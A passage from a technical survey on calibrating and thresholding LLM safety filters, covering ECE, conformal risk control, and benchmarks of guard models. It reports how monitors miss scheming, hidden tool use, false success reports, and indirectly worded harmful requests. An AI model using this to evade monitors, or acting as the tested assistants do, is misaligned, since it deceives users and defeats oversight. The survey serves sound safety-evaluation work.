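Nearly every filter described so far compares a score with a threshold, and lowering SEAT's threshold by 0.05 tripled the number of successful attacks. A developer therefore needs to know what a given score means and whether a threshold chosen on old data will still produce the intended error rates. Many published results report only how well the scorer ranks cases, which is not enough to determine either.

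### Three properties that can fail separately

Scores in this part are probabilities of harm. A scorer ranks well if it usually gives unsafe responses higher scores than safe ones. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A scorer is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies of harm. A threshold is reliable if it produces the error rate the developer chose it for, such as a false positive rate of 1%.

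A scorer can rank responses perfectly and still be miscalibrated. If every safe response scores 0.90 and every unsafe one 0.95, a threshold of 0.93 makes no mistakes, but none of the responses that score 0.90 are unsafe, when calibration would require 90% of them to be. Calibrated scores can also fail to rank responses. If 10% of responses are unsafe and every response scores 0.1, the scores are exactly calibrated but don't separate safe responses from unsafe ones. A threshold of 0.5 then meets any limit on false positives, but only because the filter never acts.

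A threshold can fail even when the scores stay calibrated and the ranking gets no worse. In the illustrative table below, 1% of responses that score 0.01 and 60% of those that score 0.6 are unsafe, in both the test data and live traffic. Live traffic differs only in having more borderline responses.

| | Responses scoring 0.01 | Responses scoring 0.6 | False positive rate at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
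| Test data | 9,900 (99 unsafe) | 100 (60 unsafe) | 40 of 9,841, or 0.4% |
| Live traffic | 9,000 (90 unsafe) | 1,000 (600 unsafe) | 400 of 9,310, or 4.3% |

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false positive rate when the harmless traffic changes, and warns that curated instruction datasets can differ substantially from what chatbot users write. *SpecGuard* (2026) tests a detector of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. A trigger lowered the detector's score in all four domains tested, and AUROC was 0.874 even on news summaries, a hard case. But the typical score of clean prompts differed between domains, so each domain needed its own threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) judges a probe by its error rates at the old threshold, and counts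 it as damaged if an update of the base model changes its false positives by a factor of two or more.

### Expected calibration error

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts a classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives to its own verdict, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct:

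ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, N is the total number of verdicts, acc(b) is the share of verdicts in bin b that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. The table shows a worked example with 1,000 made-up verdicts.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 70% | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 points |
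| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 70% | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 90% | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points |

The ECE is 8.6%, but it depends on how the verdicts are binned. If all 1,000 were in a single bin, the underconfidence in the first row would cancel part of the overconfidence in the others, and the ECE would be 6.6%. Small samples also inflate the ECE. If a bin holds four verdicts, each with a stated confidence of 80% and a true 80% chance of being correct, chance alone produces an average gap of 16 points between stated confidence and observed accuracy.

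A useless scorer can have an ECE of zero, as the one that always outputs 0.1 did. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore treats ECE as a secondary diagnostic and relies mainly on measures such as the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate the cases. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

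### How well guard models were calibrated in 2024

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks, using 15 bins. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). They note that an ECE above 10% usually counts as poor. Several guards, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The Llama Guard models usually erred towards "safe". On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 4% of safe ones.

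The averages combine datasets with very different ECEs. WildGuard's ranged from 4.4% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. The 4.4% comes from a set that contains only harmful prompts, where a guard that always answered "unsafe" with full confidence would have an ECE of zero.

In the most quoted result, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on attack prompts from HarmBench. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that a guard can classify well and still state unreliable probabilities. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The other 21.5 points would have to come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence, but WildGuard is usually overconfident. One of the figures may rest on a different calculation. The other five guards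 that classify prompts had ECEs between 40% and 69% on the same set, so the broader finding doesn't depend on WildGuard's result.

Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. On responses to attack prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for Qwen and 37.3% for Koala, an early open chat model. These groups contain only 33 to 69 responses each, so chance accounts for some of the spread. But the guard's accuracy varied too, and Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on one model's responses generalise poorly to others. Nearly every guard had an ECE of zero on GPT-4's responses because GPT-4 refused the attacks plainly. On GPT-3.5's responses, the ECE was 9% with WildGuard and 39% with the first Llama Guard. Replacing the base model may therefore improve or worsen a filter's calibration even if the filter itself stays the same.

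Part of the cause seems to be that guards classify the prompt when they should classify the response. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space and had Llama Guard 3 classify them. It gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones. A guard that relies on the prompt this much will misclassify refusals, and its errors will change with the mix of prompts.

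### Correcting the scores after training

Retraining a guard model takes a lot of resources, so Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that leave its weights unchanged. A guard model outputs either "safe" or "unsafe". Its probability of harm comes from the logits of those two words, the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities.

Temperature scaling divides both logits by a constant T, chosen to fit the probabilities to some labelled examples. With T = 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 87.5%. The correction preserves the order of the scores and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdicts.

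Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It runs the guard on an empty input, treats any difference between the verdicts' probabilities as bias, and divides each verdict's probability by the probability it had on the empty input. WildGuard assigns "safe" a probability of 99.5% when the prompt is a single space. The correction therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005 = 199, which raises a 1% probability of "unsafe" to 67%. On the two sets that contain only harmful prompts, this lowered WildGuard's ECE to almost zero. On the OpenAI Moderation set, where more than two-thirds of the prompts are safe, it raised the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%.

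Batch calibration estimates a guard's bias from its average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled inputs, so it treats a high average as bias even when the inputs really are harmful. If every prompt is harmful and the average probability of harm is 90%, the method divides the odds of harm by nine, which lowers a probability of 90% to 50%. On one of the all-harmful sets, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%.

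The table shows average ECE for some of the guards.

| Guard and task | No correction | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

Contextual calibration gave the lowest average calibration error for four of the six guards on prompts, and temperature scaling for six of the nine on responses, but the gains were mostly small. Each method corrects one kind of error and applies the same correction to every input. A single temperature cannot correct a guard that is overconfident on one dataset and underconfident on another. Contextual calibration relies on the guard's scores for an empty input, which are a poor guide to its scores for a long conversation.

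Temperature scaling works much better when the labelled examples used to choose the temperature resemble the data it will correct. Liu and colleagues chose most of their temperatures on the alarming-sounding prompts of XSTest. For Llama Guard 3 on WildGuard's test responses, the temperature chosen on XSTest raised the ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while one chosen on 100 examples from WildGuard's own training data lowered it to 8.6%.

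Later studies found the same dependence. *Safety-Flag* (2026) used four general language models as moderators, choosing the temperature on half of a dataset and testing it on the other half. ECE fell from 12.5–19.8% to 3.5–5.1%. The best temperatures lay between 5.7 and 8.1, so the original scores were extremely overconfident. At T = 5.9, for example, a confidence of 99% becomes 69%. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to smuggle instructions into a model's input, on a mixture of shifted datasets. After temperature scaling, one version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 still had an ECE of 57%. Before scaling, it had given the attacks it missed an average probability of only 1%, so no temperature could have raised them above 50%.

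Good calibration can also fail to remove the false positives. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two other prompt-injection detectors had an AUROC of about 0.998 and an ECE of 1.1%. Temperature scaling halved the ECE, but the detectors still blocked the same harmless inputs that looked like attacks. Any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves those inputs ranked above many real attacks, so fixing the problem requires changing the training data or the scorer.

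### Measurements on newer guards

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on datasets held out from its own guard's training. The table shows four of them. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so it measures ranking.

| Guard | AUPRC | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on a single dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 3.2%, 26.9% |
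| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% | 2.1%, 23.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 1.9%, 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% | 2.5%, 26.6% |

Of the 13 guards, Qwen3Guard ranked cases best but was worse calibrated than the older Llama Guard 3. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and uses the difference between the logarithms as its score, rather than choosing between two verdict words. Its developers, Lek and colleagues, credit this design for its better calibration. That is plausible, but they tested the design separately only for its effect on classification. Even LLaDA-Guard's ECE varied eightfold between datasets.

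Small differences in ECE between studies mean little. Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 12.7% for WildGuard on BeaverTails, and Liu and colleagues measured 23.2% for it on their own sample of that benchmark.

Some guards give scores that leave almost no choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Practically all of this guard's scores (99.8%) were close to 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%. ResponseGuard, the paper's own guard, gives a verdict without written reasoning. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. Its confidence scores also helped identify doubtful verdicts. Deferring the least confident half of the cases reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%.

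Although ResponseGuard was well calibrated, checking responses sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5 interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, while stopping 95.0% of harmful ones early. The ECE is based on one verdict per case, but a harmless answer has to pass every check to avoid interruption.

Training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards for robustness to changes in wording and reports 35% to 40% lower ECE for Llama Guard models, although the 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of at least 23% on BeaverTails. *UniGuard* (2026) added a calibration term to the training loss. Its guard decides a case only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves the case to reviewers. The developers set the threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases in development data. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, it decided 73%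 to 78% of cases, while a version trained without the calibration term decided only 34% to 42%. This is good evidence that better-calibrated confidence can make a threshold transfer, at least for deferral.

### What a flag means when harm is rare

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The filter flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If a distribution shift lowers recall to 40% and raises the false positive rate to 0.3%, the filter flags 40 harmful exchanges and about 3,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.3% of its flags are correct.

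| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| After the shift | 40 | 3,000 | 1.3% |

Reviewers now have almost three times as many flags to read and find fewer than half as many harmful exchanges. If recall alone had fallen, the number of flags would have dropped only from 1,090 to 1,040, which would be easy to miss. These changes would barely affect the ECE. Even if the filter had stated 95% confidence in all 1,090 original flags, they would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to an ECE computed over the million exchanges.

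The problem is hard to see on benchmarks because often about half of a benchmark's cases are harmful. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured the effect on a classifier that separates phishing and spam from legitimate email. On a balanced test set, 99.2% of its flags were right. When only 2% of the emails were malicious, 70.7% of its flags were right, with the same recall and false positive rate. If one email in 10,000 were malicious, about 1.2% would be right.

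The same arithmetic applies to the score itself. If a scorer is calibrated on data in which half the cases are unsafe, its score has to be adjusted for live traffic:

live odds of harm = s / (1 − s) × (unsafe share / safe share in live traffic)

On balanced data, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an exchange is harmful. When one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the odds become 9 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.09%. A score of 0.999 corresponds to 9%, and only a score of 0.9999 means that the exchange is as likely to be harmful as not. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities need this adjustment too, because Lek and colleagues assume equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases when they convert its score to a probability. Giving rare unsafe examples extra weight in training distorts the scores in the same way as balancing the data.

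The adjustment assumes that live traffic and the benchmark differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless exchanges, so that each kind looks the same in both. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats a change in proportions as a separate hypothesis from a change in the inputs, which calls for a different correction. The adjustment also requires an estimate of the share of live exchanges that are harmful. It never changes the order of the scores, so a developer who only wants to flag the riskiest 1,000 exchanges doesn't need it.

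### A limit on false interventions

A developer who cannot estimate the share of harm might still want to limit the damage to safe responses. Einbinder and colleagues prove such a limit for value-filtered decoding with a threshold c. Its score is the value V, the probability of a *safe* ending, so here a low number is the alarming one. Let p be a prompt's safety rate, meaning the share of the base model's responses to it that are safe. Then

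P( V falls below c at some point | the response is safe ) ≤ c/(1 − c) × mean of (1 − p)/p over safe cases

With c = 0.5, the first factor is 1. If every prompt has p = 0.9, the filter disturbs at most 11% of safe responses. If every prompt has p = 0.5, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Lowering c to 0.2 reduces the limit for p = 0.9 to 2.8%.

Prompts with a high p supply more of the safe cases. When the mean is weighted accordingly, it equals the overall share of unsafe responses divided by the overall share of safe ones. In the three datasets that Einbinder and colleagues used, 76% to 86% of unfiltered responses were harmless, so the limit at c = 0.5 is between 16% and 32%. In traffic with one unsafe response in 10,000, the limit would be 0.01%.

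The proof follows a ratio that compares how probable the text so far is among unsafe responses and among safe ones:

S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p)

In the earlier two-step example, the value is 0.48 before the first word, 0.2 after "Here" and 0.9 after "I". Among safe responses, 25% begin with "Here", where S is 3.69, and 75% begin with "I", where S is 0.10, so S averages 1, its starting value. At every later token too, the expected next value of S among safe responses equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with this property that starts at 1 has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. V falls below c exactly when S exceeds (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so setting k to this number gives the limit for one prompt.

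At c = 0.3, the limit in this example is 46%. The actual rate is 25%, because the filter rejects "Here" and a quarter of safe responses begin with that word. The limit does not grow with response length, unlike the false alarm rate of a gate that makes independent errors at each check.

These results require exact values, which no real filter has. With a learned scorer, S need not average 1 among safe responses, so the inequality does not apply. If the scorer gave "I" a value of 0.25 instead of 0.9, the filter at c = 0.3 would reject both openings and disturb every safe response, although the formula gives an upper bound of 46%.

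### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Einbinder and colleagues recover a guarantee by choosing the threshold from data. Their method, conformal risk control, works with any scorer and needs a set of safe responses that the base model wrote without the filter. For each one, the developer records the lowest score it reached, because the filter would have intervened if and only if that score was below the threshold. For n safe responses and a permitted rate α of false interventions, the developer chooses the highest threshold at which the number of responses that would have triggered the filter is at most

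⌊(n + 1) × α⌋ − 1

The brackets mean rounding down. With 999 safe responses and α = 5%, the limit is 49, so the threshold is the 50th lowest of the recorded scores. A new safe response from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It triggers the filter only if it takes one of the lowest 50, which has a probability of 5%. The "− 1" accounts for the new response. For a permitted rate of 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 safe responses, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the lowest score.

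In tests by Einbinder and colleagues, the rate of false interventions closely followed α. They tried α values from 5% to 85%, and the noise experiment described earlier used 45%, 65% and 85% on its three datasets. Much of the safety in that experiment therefore depended on settings that allowed the filter to change about half or more of all safe responses.

The guarantee holds however poor the scorer is, but a poor scorer makes the filter less useful. It will give some safe responses very low scores, so the method has to set a lenient threshold that lets harmful text through. Bista and colleagues show how much usefulness can be lost this way. They set thresholds for three email classifiers, targeting 1% false positives, first in the ordinary way on validation data and then with a conformal method on 2,000 legitimate emails.

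| Classifier | Ordinary threshold: false positives, recall | Conformal threshold: false positives, recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small fine-tuned model | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

Claude's scores took only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o's only ten, so each step of the threshold reclassified a large group of emails at once. For the same reason, temperature scaling left Claude's false positive rate at exactly 4.0%. As Bista and colleagues acknowledge, an ordinary threshold set to the right value would match the conformal one, but the conformal method finds that value before anyone has labelled the live data. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o gave finer scores and raised its recall to 73.2%, still with few false positives.

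The promised rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so a threshold chosen from one unlucky set can exceed it. With 100 legitimate emails for calibration, BERT's false positive rate was 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With 1,000, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a stricter method, Learn-Then-Test, which tests each candidate threshold statistically and limits the chance of choosing one that exceeds the target rate. If the developer has labelled violations, the same kind of guarantee can limit the harm that gets past the filter. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies it to the fields of an AI agent's tool calls, with separate thresholds and error budgets for fields with different roles.

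### Why the guarantee needs similar data

The argument about 1,000 equally likely places relies on the calibration responses and the new one being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. Random samples from the same traffic are exchangeable. If live responses tend to score lower than the calibration responses, a new response is more likely to land among the lowest 50, and the 5% guarantee fails.

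Bista and colleagues tested this by calibrating BERT on legitimate emails from the Enron company and applying the threshold to those from another public collection, SpamAssassin. The false positive rate was 2.1% against a target of 1%, compared with 1.1% when they calibrated on SpamAssassin itself. Claude's rate stayed below the target whichever collection was used for calibration. These failures are modest, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will be. If ε is the total variation distance between the old and new legitimate emails, the guaranteed upper bound on the false positive rate rises from α to α + ε. A simple classifier could identify an email's source with 97.7% accuracy, so ε was probably close to 1, which would make the bound almost uninformative.

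A new language or topic can break exchangeability for a safety filter, and so can a new base model, because its safe responses may be worded differently. Longer responses can also break it, even if the wording stays the same, since the lowest of 2,000 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of 200. A change in the policy moves some responses into or out of the safe group. Labelling mistakes also carry over into the guarantee, because the labels determine which responses count as safe.

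The guarantee on the false positive rate still holds if the share of harmful traffic rises but the distribution of safe responses stays the same, because the calibration uses only safe responses. For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover recall. New attacks could cut recall from 90% to 40% while the false positive rate stayed on target.

Bista and colleagues advise developers to collect fresh legitimate examples and recalculate the threshold after any change to the scorer. Changing the base model calls for the same step, using safe responses from the new model. Developers can also reweight old calibration examples to approximate the new traffic, but only if they know how the traffic has changed and the old examples include cases like the new ones.

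## Prompts and failures missing from the training data

Reweighting old examples or resetting a threshold helps only if the old data include something like the new data. When a filter's input involves a language, format or kind of harm missing from its training data, its scores can be badly wrong while still indicating high confidence.

### Why a scorer can be wrong with high confidence

A classifier learns whatever features separate safe from unsafe text in its training data, whether or not they relate to harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model from the company Astroware, describes an early design in which the developers translated only the harmful training prompts into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it gave a near-certain "unsafe" score to the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

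The confidence comes from the usual training loss, under which each example's influence on the classifier's score is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label. An unsafe example scored 0.5 has a gap of 0.5, and one scored 0.99 has a gap of 0.01. Once the script alone has brought most unsafe examples from 0.5 to 0.99, they have a fiftieth of their original influence, and the classifier learns little more from them about what makes a text harmful. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes this process and adds that the classifier then overfits the few training examples on which the shortcut fails. Validation data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a classifier that relies on it can still get good validation results.

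A classifier can also fail when a feature it relies on is missing from the test data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* describes a companion task in which a classifier had to tell AI-written solutions from human ones. All the training solutions were mathematical, but 84% of the test solutions came from other fields. A "Final Answer" marker, the strongest feature in the report's list, appeared in 93.6% of the training samples and in none of the test samples. A safety scorer that relies on alarming words would fail in the same way on a politely worded threat.

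### The MOOD benchmark

Published guard models are hard to test for this weakness because their developers train them on large safety datasets that probably include most known kinds of harm. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guards on deliberately restricted data. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

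The training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One language model wrote responses at a requested level of harm, and another judged how harmful they were. Feng and colleagues left seven kinds of failure out of the training set and built a test set for each. To check that none had slipped in, they had a language model look for each failure's defining property. It found the property in at least 93% of the relevant test conversations and in under 3% of the labelled training conversations, except for one failure, whose property it found in 8% of the training conversations. They attribute most of the matches in the training data to the judge's mistakes.

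Each guard's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations like those in training. The table shows results for a guard built on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | Gives harmful responses like those in training | 90.8% |
| Controlling | Steers users towards acts that harm them | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users at the expense of the truth | 49.9% |
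| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning and hides it | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool use | Calls tools without telling the user | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Invents a tool or hides its failure | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% |

The guard's recall averages 31.3% over the seven unfamiliar sets. The paper's average of 38.8% also includes the familiar harm.

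The guard did best on manipulative advice, which resembles the harmful advice in its training data, and failed almost completely on code and tool use. In one test conversation, a user asks for a music playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Feng and colleagues explain that tool calls in the training data always succeed and are labeled "safe", so the guard treats every tool call as safe.

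Larger guards did somewhat better on average, but each of the six that Feng and colleagues trained, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, caught 0.0% of the insecure code. Using the highest score from five guards didn't help either, because they made nearly the same mistakes.

MOOD tests classifiers that read whole conversations, so its percentages do not apply directly to a filter that acts mid-response. Such a filter can also miss failures absent from its training data, and the problem may be worse there. In the playlist example, nothing is wrong until the assistant's last message, so the filter has only a sentence or two in which to act. Repeated checks also require a stricter threshold to keep false positives at 1% per conversation, which lowers recall. A value scorer would also miss the kinds of failure missed by the judge that labelled its training data, which could include insecure code.

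### Whether more varied training data is enough

Commercial guards train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and that variety may help them recognise new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the test sets to the training data. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because some test sets resemble each other. For example, a guard trained on hidden tool use also gets better at detecting invented tools.

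They therefore compared two arrangements for each failure. In the "union" arrangement, six guards each train on the original data plus one of the other six test sets, and a conversation counts as caught if any of the six flags it. In the "all-but-one" arrangement, a single guard trains on the original data plus all six sets. Both arrangements benefit when the sets resemble each other, but only the second combines the varied examples in one model. If variety itself helps a guard generalize, the single guard should perform better.

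| Gemma 2 9B, recall on | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average of the seven | 47.0% | 51.8% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably, and the results for all six guard sizes support this. At every size, the all-but-one guard did better on scheming, did worse on controlling behaviour, and caught no more than about 10% of the insecure code.

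The comparison probably understates the value of variety, though. Each of the six guards in the union has a 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single guard is held to 1%. Both the union and the single guard also did far better than the original guard's 31.3%. Some of that gain comes from related test sets, but real training data would often include failures similar to future ones too. Varied data therefore seems worth collecting, although it still leaves some failures almost entirely undetected.

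### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Feng and colleagues propose a second safeguard, a detector that checks whether a conversation resembles the training data. They tested several such detectors, and two worked best.

One uses perplexity. They fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations and measured how badly it predicts a new one:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens) )

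The other uses the guard's own activations h at the last token of the conversation. It computes their Mahalanobis distance from the activations for safe training conversations, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

With a single activation, this would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. The matrix extends the idea to thousands of activations that vary together. The monitor then adds the detector's score to the guard's:

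combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar harm, so they needed no examples of the unfamiliar failures.

Adding both detectors raised the paper's overall average from 38.8% to 45.7%, and the average over the seven unfamiliar sets from 31.3% to 39.2%. Recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0% on jailbreaks and from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming. A guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors slightly outperformed one with 32 billion parameters and no detector. But the detectors barely helped where the guard was weakest. Recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 0.6%, and recall on hidden tool use fell slightly.

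Perplexity misses short anomalies because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose the tokens in a 500-token conversation have an average negative log-probability of 2. A false claim that raises ten of them to 6 increases the average to only 2.08, while flattery that raises 200 of them to 3 increases it to 2.4. A filter could reduce this dilution by averaging over only the latest tokens.

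The Mahalanobis detector produced its largest relative gains on tool use and code. In a plot by Feng and colleagues, activations for these categories lay furthest from those for familiar conversations. The absolute gains were small. With this detector alone, the Gemma guard's recall was 1.8% on insecure code and 8.5% on hidden tool use.

Most unfamiliar text is harmless, so detectors that flag unfamiliar text can raise false alarms. MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with the perplexity detector added, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector, and 97.8% with both. When Feng and colleagues included 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the data for the Mahalanobis detector, the rate with that detector fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

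That fix is easy, but it depended on the experimenters knowing that the gap was Swahili. A developer would have to discover each such kind of harmless text separately, usually after the filter had blocked some users. The 7.6% rate is also still far above the 1% target. The guard's own rate of 0% doesn't prove that it understands Swahili, because MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations and a guard that ignored all Swahili text would also score 0%.

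To use such a detector during decoding, a developer would need to collect new reference activations from unfinished responses, because the Mahalanobis reference data come from the ends of conversations. Steering also produces text that the base model would rarely write, so the detector might react to the filter's own interventions. The detector seems better suited to sending a response for a closer check than to stopping it.

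### Public prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten published guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly present harmful requests as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell 57.2 points on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, and Young describes it as the best at generalising.

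These gaps reflect differences in both harm detection and the mix of harmless and harmful prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything therefore gets many public prompts right and few new ones, even if it is equally poor at detecting harm in both sets. The published totals are enough to estimate recall on the harmful prompts alone. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.

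| Guard | Accuracy, public and new | Recall on harmful prompts, public | Recall on harmful prompts, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0%, 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1%, 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1%, 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2%, 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard's 26-point gap disappears because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either group. Granite's gap disappears too, but it caught only half the harmful prompts and handled just 66% of the harmless ones correctly. A small gap doesn't make a filter good when its performance is this low to begin with. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard show real and large drops, but even then both caught about as many new harmful prompts as Llama Guard, or more.

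### Contamination or harder wording

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public test prompts (contamination), but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ in style from the public ones, many of which state their harmful purpose openly. They may simply be harder, because Young wrote them to test particular kinds of attack.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) offers a way to separate the two explanations. The study used three wordings (indirect, direct and blunt) of each of 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks, keeping the intent the same. One wording was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones.

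Wording alone can therefore produce a drop of 59 points, about as large as the one Young found. Memorised prompts also don't explain the 99% well. Gemma 4 31B, the chat model in the study, answered about as many of the original requests as of the direct versions, which suggests that most originals were direct and most blunt versions were new text. Qwen3Guard could not have memorised those word for word.

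Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. The guard originally flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Shifting its activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt wording raised that to 100%. The same kind of shift, computed only from harmless requests, raised it to 96%. This is good evidence that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) similarly found that deleting words associated with attacks sharply lowered prompt guards' rejection rates, even though the intent stayed the same.

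Harder wording seems to be the main reason for Qwen3Guard's drop, but contamination probably contributes too. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fomin in which random splits of the data inflated a ranking score by up to 8.4 points, compared with tests that left out a whole dataset. Developers can also tune a guard to a benchmark without copying its prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a multilingual guard whose corrective training data was based on failures on the same benchmark used to test it.

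The result matters for filters that act on responses because the base model has the same weakness. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt form and 340 in their indirect form. Two probes on Gemma, applied at the prompt, caught only 21% and 22% of those 340. Karne did not test guards on the responses, where the harm may be easier to see. But at the start of a response, a scorer has little to use besides the prompt, so it would probably miss the harm too until the content became explicit.

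### Putting each feature under both labels

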